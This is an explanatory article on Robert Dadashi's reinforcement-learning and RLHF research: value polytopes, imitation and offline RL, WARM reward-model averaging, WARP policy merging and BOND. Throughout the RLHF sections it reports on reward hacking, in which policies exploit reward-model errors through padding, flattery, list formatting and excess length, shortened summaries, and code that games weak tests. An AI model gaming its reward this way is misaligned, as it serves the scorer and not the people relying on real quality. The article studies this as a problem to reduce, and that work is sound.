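# Robert Dadashi's work on weight-averaged reward models and RLHF post-training

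## Dadashi's career, his early reinforcement-learning papers and how RLHF works

Robert Dadashi is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in Paris. He began in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and since late 2022 he has worked mainly on language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies RL to language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments about which of two responses is better, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained heavily against it can learn to exploit its errors. Several papers that Dadashi has co-authored since 2024 address this weakness. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one, while WARP and BOND change how the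 language model is trained.

Dadashi is a Senior Staff Research Scientist, according to *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*. From 2019 to 2022 he led fundamental research on distributional RL (which predicts the whole spread of future rewards instead of their average), imitation learning, offline RL and RLHF, and he contributed to Acme, a software library for building RL agents. In late 2022 and early 2023 he built the RLHF layer of the first version of Bard, the Google chatbot that is now the Gemini app. Since late 2023 he has led post-training, the training that follows pre-training, for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In early 2025 he also led post-training of Gemini Nano v3, an on-device model that runs on the Pixel 10 phone.

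That was the case as of March 2026. By June, Léonard Hussenot, a frequent co-author, was describing himself on his homepage as the leader of the Gemma post-training team. The two may share the job, or Dadashi may have moved on, but neither seems to have been publicly announced. Dadashi also seems to have no published talks or interviews discussing AI risk or alignment. His public record consists of papers written with teams, so a sentence in one of them may not reflect his own opinion.

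### Early papers on reinforcement learning

RL treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (the positions of a robot's joints, say), takes an action (a set of forces on those joints) and receives a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The value function of a policy, written V, gives the expected total reward from each state onward when the agent follows that policy. In this total, a reward i steps ahead is multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The action-value function, Q, gives the same expected total for a given state and first action.

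In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) studied the shape formed by the value functions of all possible policies for a task with finitely many states and actions. They proved that this shape is a polytope, a figure with flat sides, which may be dented and may cross itself. The proof builds on a "line theorem". If the policy varies in only one state, the value functions form a straight line segment, and no state's value falls from the lower end of the segment to the upper.

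Two states are enough to see this, since each value function is then a point in the plane. In the paper's simplest example the agent can wait in state s₁ for no reward, or leave for a reward of 1 and end the task in s₂. If it leaves with probability μ at each step, then

V(s₁) = μ / (1 − γ(1 − μ)), and V(s₂) = 0.

The values fill the segment from 0 to 1, but unevenly. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves half the time already gets 0.91. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has a real choice in both states. The four policies that never randomize give the corners (0.16, 1.89), (−0.81, 1.26), (−0.95, −0.35) and (−2.47, −1.71). Joining them in that order and closing the loop makes a bow tie, with two sides crossing near (−0.88, 0.46). The first corner belongs to the optimal policy, which has the highest value in both states.

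Dadashi and colleagues then plotted how standard algorithms move through this figure. Policy iteration jumped from corner to corner. Value iteration passed through points outside the figure, which correspond to no policy. Policy gradient, the family of methods that RLHF mostly uses, could slow sharply near the edges, where the policy is almost deterministic and the gradient vanishes. The pinch in the bow tie caused no particular slowdown, although it looks like a place where an algorithm would get stuck. The paper aims to improve understanding and proposes no new algorithm. Dadashi and colleagues left open how the geometry extends to continuous states and actions.

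The next paper addressed imitation learning, in which the agent has recordings of an expert but no reward function. The leading methods in 2020 were adversarial. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and rewarded the agent when the discriminator confused the two. Training two networks against each other is often unstable and needs a lot of tuning. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) replaced the discriminator with a fixed calculation based on the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto another. If each recorded expert step is a hole and each agent step is a pile of dirt, the best way to fill the holes depends on where all the piles are, which isn't known until the episode ends. PWIL therefore fills greedily, moving each new pile to the nearest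 holes that still have room and giving a higher reward for a shorter move. The total work of greedy filling is never less than the true distance, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that distance.

PWIL's reward has two constants, and the same values worked on all six simulated locomotion and reaching tasks. Compared with DAC, a strong adversarial method, PWIL's final performance was better on four tasks, level on one and worse on Reacher, the simplest. DAC learned from fewer interactions on three tasks, though "Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" points out that tuning DAC takes interactions too. The most striking result was on Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints, where PWIL averaged above 7,000 points from a single demonstration with only one step in twenty kept. A score of 5,000, which other work had counted as solving the task, corresponds to standing; at 7,000 the body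 runs. Giving expert states unlimited capacity, which let the agent earn reward by staying near a few of them, sharply reduced performance on three tasks. Measuring distance without rescaling each dimension reduced performance on all but one task, so the method depends heavily on how distance is measured.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) is partly about how to get a good measure of distance. Offline RL learns a policy from a fixed log of past experience, without trying any actions itself. The log covers only some of the possible actions, so a neural network that estimates Q has to extrapolate to the rest. Some of these estimates are far too high. The policy then picks those actions, training feeds the inflated values back into the estimates for earlier states, and no real experience corrects them.

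Their remedy, PLOFF, pays the policy a bonus for staying close to the log, with closeness measured by a learned distance d between pairs of states and actions. The distance satisfies

d(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · average over a′ of d(s₁′, a′; s₂′, a′),

where s₁′ and s₂′ are the states that follow and a′ is a random next action, the same in both. Two situations are close if they pay the same now and would go on paying alike under the same random actions. Dadashi and colleagues proved that exactly one distance satisfies this equation, though only for environments without randomness. The bonus shrinks exponentially with the distance to the nearest logged example.

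On the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert level, the same learning algorithm averaged 7.3 on locomotion without the bonus and 48.0 with it. On hand manipulation, the averages were −0.6 and 45.0. The best rival, CQL, scored 52.3 and 40.3. Replacing the learned distance with ordinary Euclidean distance gave 47.0 and 43.2, differences well within the noise. At least on these tasks, nearly all of the gain came from staying near the data and very little from learning the distance, though Dadashi and his coauthors expected the learned version to matter more for images. PLOFF and its rivals failed on logs of random behavior and on most of the small human-recorded logs. A companion paper by largely the same group, which Google Research's *Robert Dadashi* page lists under 2022, described the approach as "anti-exploration" because it subtracts the bonus that usually rewards novelty.

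Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (AQuaDem), used human data to shrink the set of actions itself. With a short list of actions an agent can simply compare their Q values and take the highest. A robot hand has a continuum of them, in at least 24 dimensions, and even two settings per dimension would make about 16 million combinations. AQuaDem learns from demonstrations a list of K candidate actions for each state, Ψ₁(s) to Ψ_K(s), by minimizing

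−log Σₖ exp(−‖Ψₖ(s) − a‖² / T),

where a is what the human did and T is a temperature. At low T the loss is small as soon as one candidate lies near the human's action. With K = 1 the method reduces to plain copying, which averages. In a grid world where the demonstrator starts out going either up or right, plain copying gives a diagonal move that the demonstrator never makes there, while AQuaDem recovers both real options. If T is too low, however, stray candidates appear that no human ever chose.

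The team tested AQuaDem on four tasks with a simulated hand, using 25 human episodes per task from a virtual-reality rig and a reward only for success. Ten candidate actions per state worked best. The agent succeeded often at opening a door, turning a pen and hammering a nail, far more often than a standard continuous method given the same demonstrations. Every method did poorly on Relocate, where the ball and its target move every episode, and AQuaDem reached 50% only after longer training and tuning for that task alone. On the door task, the standard agents collected more total reward than AQuaDem by slapping the handle and yanking the door back, but they didn't succeed more often. When trained by imitation alone, AQuaDem matched human success rates on every task but Relocate. It also beat the continuous method when the human data was aimless play at a simulated desk, though two-level discretization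 did about as well as AQuaDem there, where actions had only five dimensions.

### How RLHF works

The same terms apply to a language model. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response. This setup still lacks a reward because nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

Before RLHF, developers pre-train the model on huge amounts of text and then fine-tune it on a small, curated set of example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *The Post-Training Frontier*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Sharma, 2026), places a "mid-training" stage on narrower data between the two. RLHF starts from the resulting SFT model. Nathan Lambert, who teaches an online course on RLHF, stresses that the best results still need SFT, and that preference training differs from it by changing responses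 as a whole.

The next step is to collect preferences. People, or sometimes another model, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model r then learns to give each prompt x and response y a single score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking competitors from paired contests. It sets the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ at

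P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

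The policy π then trains to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_SFT(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy equals the SFT model and grows as the policy drifts away from it. The SFT model is the anchor here, meaning the model from which drift is measured, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

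REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest way to climb this objective. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts β times the log-ratio above to get a net reward R. It then changes the parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where the baseline b is typically the average net reward of other responses. A response that beats the baseline becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so. The baseline leaves the average direction unchanged and only reduces the noise.

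If this training reached its optimum, the policy π(y|x) would be proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the SFT model gives some response a probability of 1%, and the reward model scores it two points above all the others, which have equal scores. With β = 2, its probability rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 36%, and with β = 0.2 to over 99%. This is the intended effect if the response deserves its higher score, but if the reward model has overrated it, the policy with β = 0.2 still produces it almost every time.

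Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model while real quality stalls or falls. Typical exploits are padding, flattery and confident formatting, which human judges favor somewhat and a reward model can overvalue. The problem tends to grow with training. As the policy's responses move away from the kind the reward model was trained on (a distribution shift), the scores become less reliable, even as training pushes the policy toward the highest ones. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't prove improvement, and developers need a separate check, such as fresh human comparisons.

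The 2021 offline RL paper had already addressed a similar problem, in which a learned estimate is unreliable away from its data and an optimizer exploits the errors. Its solution loosely resembles the KL penalty, since both keep the policy close to known behavior. However, PLOFF measures how far a single action lies from logged examples, while the KL penalty compares the policy with the SFT model rather than with the data the reward model learned from. The paper is also about simulated robots, and many groups were working on the same problem, so the resemblance is not enough to infer a research program.

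The penalty also applies equally to useful and harmful changes, so a large β keeps the policy close to an SFT model that may not be very good, while a small β leaves room for reward hacking. Each β gives a different trade-off between reward and KL, and a method that scores higher may simply have drifted further from the SFT model. Researchers therefore often plot reward against KL and compare whole curves.

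Best-of-N sampling is a useful point of reference on such a plot. It involves no training of the policy: the SFT model writes N responses and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL from the SFT model is about

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64. The formula follows from ranking each response by the share u of the SFT model's responses that score below it. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1) · E[log u], and E[log u] works out to −1/N. The result is exact when no two responses tie and an upper limit when they can.

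By the same reasoning, the best of N outscores a fresh single draw with probability N/(N + 1), or 80% for N = 4. So a fairly small departure from the SFT model produces a large gain in reward. That gain is measured by the reward model, however, and a larger N makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the reward model overrates. Best-of-N sampling also takes more compute, because every answer requires N generations.

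## Rewards for language models: entailment feedback and averaged reward models

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and 17 colleagues, including Dadashi, trained summarizers with a reward from an entailment classifier instead of human preferences. The classifier estimates whether one text supports another. They wanted to stop summarizers from making things up. In XSum, a standard set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, only about 20% of the reference summaries follow from the article, so a model that imitates them learns to invent details. The policy wrote a summary, and its reward was the log-probability that the article entails the summary, minus a KL penalty.

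With the largest policy and a light penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters, told to reject even slight departures from the article, accepted 57%, up from 27%. They also rated more summaries as salient (78% against 62%) and concise (61% against 35%).

The policy can't correct errors that the classifier misses. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but wasn't in the article, and the classifier accepted most additions of this kind. Entailment also doesn't measure how much information a summary contains. Among 60 summaries whose verdict flipped during training, 27 had lost a detail such as a place or a time. The smallest policy hacked the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

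### How WARM combines reward models

No ready-made classifier exists for the general quality of an answer, so most RLHF relies on reward models fitted to preferences. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024), which Dadashi wrote with six others, traces reward hacking to distribution shift, which grows as the policy trains, and to inconsistent preference labels. Labelers get tired, misunderstand the task, or rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Those who worked on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A reward model can memorize labelers' mistakes along with their real preferences.

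The established remedy was prediction ensembling, which runs several reward models and averages their scores. The memory and compute it requires grow with the number of models, and RL needs a score for every response the policy generates. WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the models' parameters instead, so only one model has to run.

The procedure starts from a single SFT model, to which the team added a final layer that outputs a score. They first trained only this layer and left the rest of the network frozen, a step called linear probing. A random final layer would have sent large, arbitrary corrections back through the network and distorted what it had already learned. Next they fine-tuned M copies on the same preference data. The copies saw the data in different orders and had slightly different learning rates and dropout (the share of units that training randomly switches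 off). In a variant called Baklava, after the diamond shape of its diagram, the copies also started from different points along the SFT run, at 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The last step is a plain average,

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M,

where φᵢ is the full list of parameters of the i-th reward model. Training still takes M fine-tunings, although they can run in parallel.

It is surprising that this works at all, because the hidden units of a neural network have no fixed order. Suppose one unit responds to rudeness and the next to repetition, and a second network has the two swapped. Both networks give the same scores, but their average has two units that each respond to a blend. Networks trained from scratch don't average well, even if they start from the same random values. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model usually do, because they stay in the same region of parameter space.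 The property is called linear mode connectivity. For any λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of [(1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂] ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy of φ₁ + λ · accuracy of φ₂.

Averaging the weights of two models produces a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. This is an empirical pattern rather than a proven result, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed it on pairs of reward models. The models have to be similar enough to average but different enough for averaging to help. Averaging checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run helped less because the early checkpoints were inaccurate and the late ones were too similar.

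### Averaging weights and averaging scores

When the models' parameters are close together, averaging the parameters gives nearly the same scores as averaging the models' scores. Each model's score is roughly the averaged model's score plus a term proportional to how far its parameters are from the average, and those deviations sum to zero. On out-of-distribution pairs, the two methods' accuracy curves almost overlapped, and averaging two models improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over either model alone. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that merging value models, which steer a language model while it writes, worked about as well as ensembling them, with small differences in both directions.

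The weight average and the ensemble behaved differently when Ramé and colleagues deliberately flipped 25% of the training labels. The weight average memorized less, reproducing the flipped labels less often and doing slightly worse on the correctly labeled training pairs. It also generalized better, doing about as well or better on new pairs of the same kind and better on pairs from other models.

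They explain this with a simplified model. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the input contains several separate features. Feature j carries the signal y·zⱼ, where the vectors zⱼ are at right angles to one another. Each training run either picks up feature j (fⱼ = 1) or misses it (fⱼ = 0), and picks it up with probability pⱼ. The network has two layers. The first lets through the features that the run picked up, and the second weights each of them by zⱼ. Feature j therefore contributes

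fⱼ · fⱼ · y|zⱼ|² = fⱼ · y|zⱼ|²

to the run's score, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. Averaging the scores of many runs turns fⱼ into pⱼ. Averaging the weights averages each layer separately, before they are multiplied, so each layer supplies a factor of pⱼ:

ensemble: pⱼ · y|zⱼ|²  weight average: pⱼ² · y|zⱼ|².

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another of equal strength, the ensemble gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. The rarer feature might be a quirk that fits some mislabeled pairs. The weight average squares these values to 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20. In a network with L layers, the exponent becomes L, so deeper networks widen the gap further. These figures assume infinitely many runs. With M runs, the expected factor in this model is p² + p(1 − p)/M, where p is the probability that a run learns the feature, so the ratio is only about 7 for two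 runs and 12 for six.

Now suppose that the labelers tended to choose longer answers and every run learned to reward length. Then p = 1 and p² = 1, so averaging does not reduce the bias. The bias even gains relative influence, because a subtle sign of quality that only half the runs learn drops from 0.5 to 0.25 while length stays at 1. Weight averaging weakens whatever only some runs learn, including useful signs of quality as well as noise. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too.

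### The summarization experiments

The experiments used one task, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The reward models were copies of PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model. A much larger model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people, and the team later used the same labeling procedure to judge the finished summaries. For the out-of-distribution test, the team assembled 92,000 pairs of summaries from models that had not produced the training data. They trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on this test, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

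In best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 1,000, the summaries that WARM selected won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a random sample from the SFT model. Every selection method in the experiment beat this weak baseline, so direct comparisons with WARM are more informative. Neither a single reward model nor an ensemble won more than half of its comparisons against the six-model WARM. WARM also kept its lead when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In one setting, the reward model ranked second on the accuracy test chose better summaries than the one ranked first, so test accuracy is an imperfect guide to choosing a reward model.

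RL puts more optimization pressure on a reward model than best-of-N sampling does. To detect reward hacking, the team tracked a control reward from a larger reward model with separate pre-training. When the policy was trained on a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it peaked higher and collapsed later, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with the six-model WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

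Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the last four were less accurate. They also found that WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needs. So part of its advantage is that the policy can move further from the SFT model before the scores stop being useful.

It is uncertain how far these numbers carry over to other uses. Summaries of Reddit posts are short and narrow in scope compared with a chatbot's tasks. The judge was also the kind of model that had labeled the training data, so the 79.4% measures agreement with that labeler. If PaLM-L overvalued some feature, a policy that learned to produce more of it would score better. Human raters would have been a more independent check.

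The comparison with ensembles is also incomplete. Because of the compute required, the team tested ensembles of only two models. WARM beat them when it also used two models, which is a fair comparison, but its larger gains came with six models, and the team didn't test an ensemble of six.

When an ensemble's members disagree about a response, the score may be unreliable, and developers can lower the reward accordingly. WARM loses this signal because its averaged model gives only one score. This loss may matter little in practice, since Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that a plain mean of the ensemble's scores usually did about as well as rules that penalize disagreement. WARM's requirement that its reward models share pre-training looks like a more serious limit.

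### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues, a Google team whose paper came out a month before WARM, measured the downside of reward models sharing the same pre-training. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on the responses that best-of-N sampling selected. Reward models with the same pre-training as the one that selected the responses tended to overrate them too, while those with a different pre-training scored them lower.

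Ensembles of reward models helped less when their members shared the same pre-training. On TL;DR, at the largest size, best-of-N sampling with a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the SFT model on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pre-training won 87.3%, and one whose members had different pre-trainings won 90%. WARM can only approximate the first kind of ensemble, which achieved less than half of the second kind's gain over a single model. But pre-training several models just to build a reward model would be very expensive at today's scale, so the second kind isn't always a realistic alternative.

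Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained to be helpful began to write about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries. With an entailment reward like the one Roit and colleagues used, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. In each case every member gave high scores to the exploit, so averaging did not correct the error. The members can disagree usefully about responses close to the training data, but they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

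Some of these shared errors seem to come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma, and finds systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. All the members of a WARM average share a base model, so such a bias would probably appear in every run, which is the p = 1 case. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which scores correlate with how closely a response matches the style of particular language models.

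Larger reward models don't reliably avoid such errors either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which one response was good and the other was designed to exploit a weakness. The models scored the good response higher in an average of 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had at least one weak category. One model scored the good response higher in only 21% of the "hedge stripping" pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

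*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also tested weight averaging, in training that runs for several rounds with new preference data each time. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave steady results and took little compute, but training one reward model on all the data together was more robust. The reward models were small, at 70 million and 160 million parameters. The averaged models had also learned from quite different data, whereas the original WARM models all learned from the same dataset, so this was a harder test of averaging.

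In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM with a policy they built so that its better responses also tended to carry an unrelated bias. Labelers who chose the better response therefore unintentionally favored the bias too. WARM and two other robust reward-modeling methods all failed to stop RL from amplifying the bias. It spread fastest with WARM, but the WARM policy also improved the most in quality, while the other two methods limited both the bias and the quality gains.

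This is roughly what the simplified model would predict, since nearly every run will learn a cue that regularly accompanies preferred responses. But the reward model was only part of the problem. In best-of-N sampling, the bias grew even with outside reward models that didn't favor it, because the biased responses were better. Hahm and colleagues created this link between bias and quality on purpose, and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

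Other researchers have changed how each reward model learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses distribution shift by periodically retraining the reward model on the existing labels, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is more likely than the SFT model to write. This beat standard RLHF on TL;DR and on a chatbot task. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce reliance on cues such as length and flattery. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response, on the theory that padding and flattery contain little information about what the user asked, and uses the decoder's error as an extra training signal. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on the RewardBench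 test rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

A model can score better on a fixed test and still develop a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward with a length penalty. Responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed confidence or accuracy. None of the 30 published bias-mitigation works the team reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out a similar trade-off.

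## Training the policy: WARP and BOND

An averaged reward model still makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends partly on how the policy trains against it. In 2024 two Google DeepMind teams, both including Dadashi and most of his WARM coauthors, proposed changes to that training. WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), led by Alexandre Ramé, merges policies from several RL runs. BOND (best-of-N distillation), led by Pier Giuseppe Sessa, trains a policy to match the results of best-of-N sampling while generating only one response. Both methods are meant to achieve more reward at a given KL divergence from the SFT model.

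### How WARP merges policies

The usual KL penalty measures drift from the SFT model throughout training, so a policy that has to move a long way to improve pays more and more for it. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, replaced this fixed anchor with one that follows the policy. After each training step,

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy,

where θ is a model's full list of parameters and μ is 0.01. This is an exponential moving average, in which recent versions of the policy count most. If the policy moves steadily, the anchor trails about 100 steps behind it. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go.

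The team tested this on Gemma 7B. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, reward stalled at about −0.62 with a penalty strength β of 0.1 and at about −0.46 with β = 0.01. With no penalty, reward rose quickly, but the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, which the team interpreted as reward hacking. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 reached higher rewards than the fixed anchor, and at low KL it matched the best fixed setting.

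WARP trains several policies this way, usually two, from the same starting model. Each has its own moving anchor, and only the order of the prompts differs. Subtracting the starting parameters from a finished policy gives its update vector δ. WARP combines two of these by spherical interpolation,

δ_merged = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) · δ₁ + sin(λΩ) · δ₂] / sin Ω,

where Ω is the angle between them and λ = 0.5 gives them equal weight. The calculation runs separately for each of the model's 28 layers.

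Spherical interpolation preserves the length of the update. Ramé and colleagues found that updates from separate RL runs were almost perpendicular, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees. For example, the perpendicular updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1. Their linear average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71, so the merged model is closer to the starting point than either policy was. Spherical interpolation gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. In the experiments, spherical interpolation raised reward above that of either policy at a slightly higher KL, while linear averaging mostly lowered the KL.

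The two merged updates in this example point in the same direction and differ only in length, so extending the linear average past its usual end point should produce much the same model. When the team tried this, the two methods did about equally well at low KL, but spherical interpolation still did better at high reward. Much of spherical interpolation's advantage may come from taking a longer step.

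WARP then moves part of the way back towards the starting model:

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged.

With the usual η of 0.3, the new model lies 30% of the way from the starting model to the merged policy. This reduces the reward somewhat, but it reduces the KL by a larger proportion. The interpolated models had more reward at a given KL than the training runs they came from, and merging up to five policies improved the results further. Interpolating back from a single policy helped much less. First averaging four checkpoints from the same run made no difference, probably because the checkpoints were too similar, as with WARM.

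The interpolated model becomes the starting point for another round of training, merging and interpolation. With a larger η, the next round starts closer to the merged model. In the second round, η = 0.5 did better at high KL, but η = 0.3 did better below a KL of about 65.

### Results and costs of WARP

The team ran five rounds and compared the resulting policies with other open-weight models on held-out prompts. A response scored 1.5 points if it was much better than the rival's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores for worse responses. The table gives average scores against Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

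| Policy | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 |
| One RL run with the moving anchor | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 |

Merging and repetition added 0.11 points to what the moving anchor achieved alone, with no further gain after round three. But the comparison isn't at equal compute, because three rounds with two policies each took 46,000 RL steps, about five times the standard run of 9,000. Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug", since it lets developers use more post-training compute to get a better model. The finished policy takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size.

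On standard benchmarks, the round-three policy beat Gemma 1.1 by 66.8 to 55.6 on GSM8K (grade-school math), 31.0 to 25.6 on MATH (harder competition problems) and 45.4 to 39.0 on MBPP (short programs). The gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was smaller, at 57.6 to 56.4. WARP's merging may not account for all of these gains, because Gemma 1.1 is a separate release and may differ from the round-three policy in other ways.

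It is harder to tell how much reward hacking took place. The WARM experiments used a larger reward model as an independent check, but the WARP team trained on the largest reward model it had, so it had no stronger one to check against. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that this reward model is accurate only near the SFT model. Their reward-KL curves improved in every round, while the side-by-side scores stopped improving after the third. Reward hacking could explain this difference, although the reward gains were also shrinking by then.

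Response length shows more clearly that two policies equally far from the SFT model can differ in how much they exploit a length bias. At the same KL, the round-three policy produced longer responses than the round-one policy. The team partly fixed this by training one policy with a length penalty and merging it with another trained without one. The merged policy produced shorter responses and had a better reward-KL curve.

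Ramé and colleagues compare WARP to iterated amplification, a proposal to build stronger AI systems in repeated rounds. In each round, several copies of a model work together and a new model learns from the result. They write that if development goes this way, safety assessment would also have to be iterative to catch risks early. The growth in length shows why, since each round starts from a model that already has some of the previous round's habits. They also say that WARP leaves other problems of RLHF unsolved and should be only one part of a wider safety effort.

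A later paper, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, includes WARP's interpolation as one way to choose the starting policy for each new round of preference collection. Interpolation is a compromise between returning to the SFT model, which discards earlier training, and continuing from the latest policy, which may have learned behaviors that later training can't remove.

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) uses interpolation on a much smaller scale, within individual training steps. In math training with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, interpolation scored 45.44 after 200 steps, compared with 40.64 for a KL penalty. With seven inner updates per step instead of three, interpolation reached 46.14, while the run with the KL penalty collapsed after step 80. These results suggest interpolation can sometimes replace the penalty, but they don't cover WARP's full loop.

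Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used the difference between two trained policies to reduce a form of reward hacking. They trained one policy to write programs that only had to pass tests with small inputs, which rewards slow code, and another that had to pass every test. Interpolating between the two gave intermediate behavior. Extrapolating past the stricter policy produced fewer time and memory failures than either policy, but wrong answers increased and the share of problems solved stayed about the same. A model extrapolated well past the strict policy wrote programs that ran 1.14 times as fast on average on problems that both could solve. Merging can evidently control a known flaw, but it needs two policies that differ in that flaw, and suppressing one kind of failure may increase another.

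### BOND and the best-of-N distribution

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, moved the extra cost of best-of-N sampling from answering to training. They derived the probability that best-of-N sampling returns each response and trained the policy to match it. If no two draws are the same, that probability is

π_BoN(y|x) = N · p(y)^(N−1) · π_SFT(y|x),

where p(y) is the response's reward quantile, the share of the SFT model's responses to the prompt that score no higher. For N = 4, a median response becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), one at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 250 times less likely. When draws can repeat, a factor between 1 and N replaces the leading N.

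The best-of-N distribution is also the optimal policy for an ordinary RLHF problem with reward r = log p(y) and KL weight β = 1/(N − 1). Substituting these values into the optimal policy, π_SFT · exp(r/β), gives π_SFT · p(y)^(N−1), which is the best-of-N distribution up to a constant. Raising N therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, with β falling from 1/3 at N = 4 to 1/63 at N = 64. The reward, log p(y), is −4.6 at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and 0 at the top, so the policy gains more by avoiding bad responses than by turning average ones into excellent ones.

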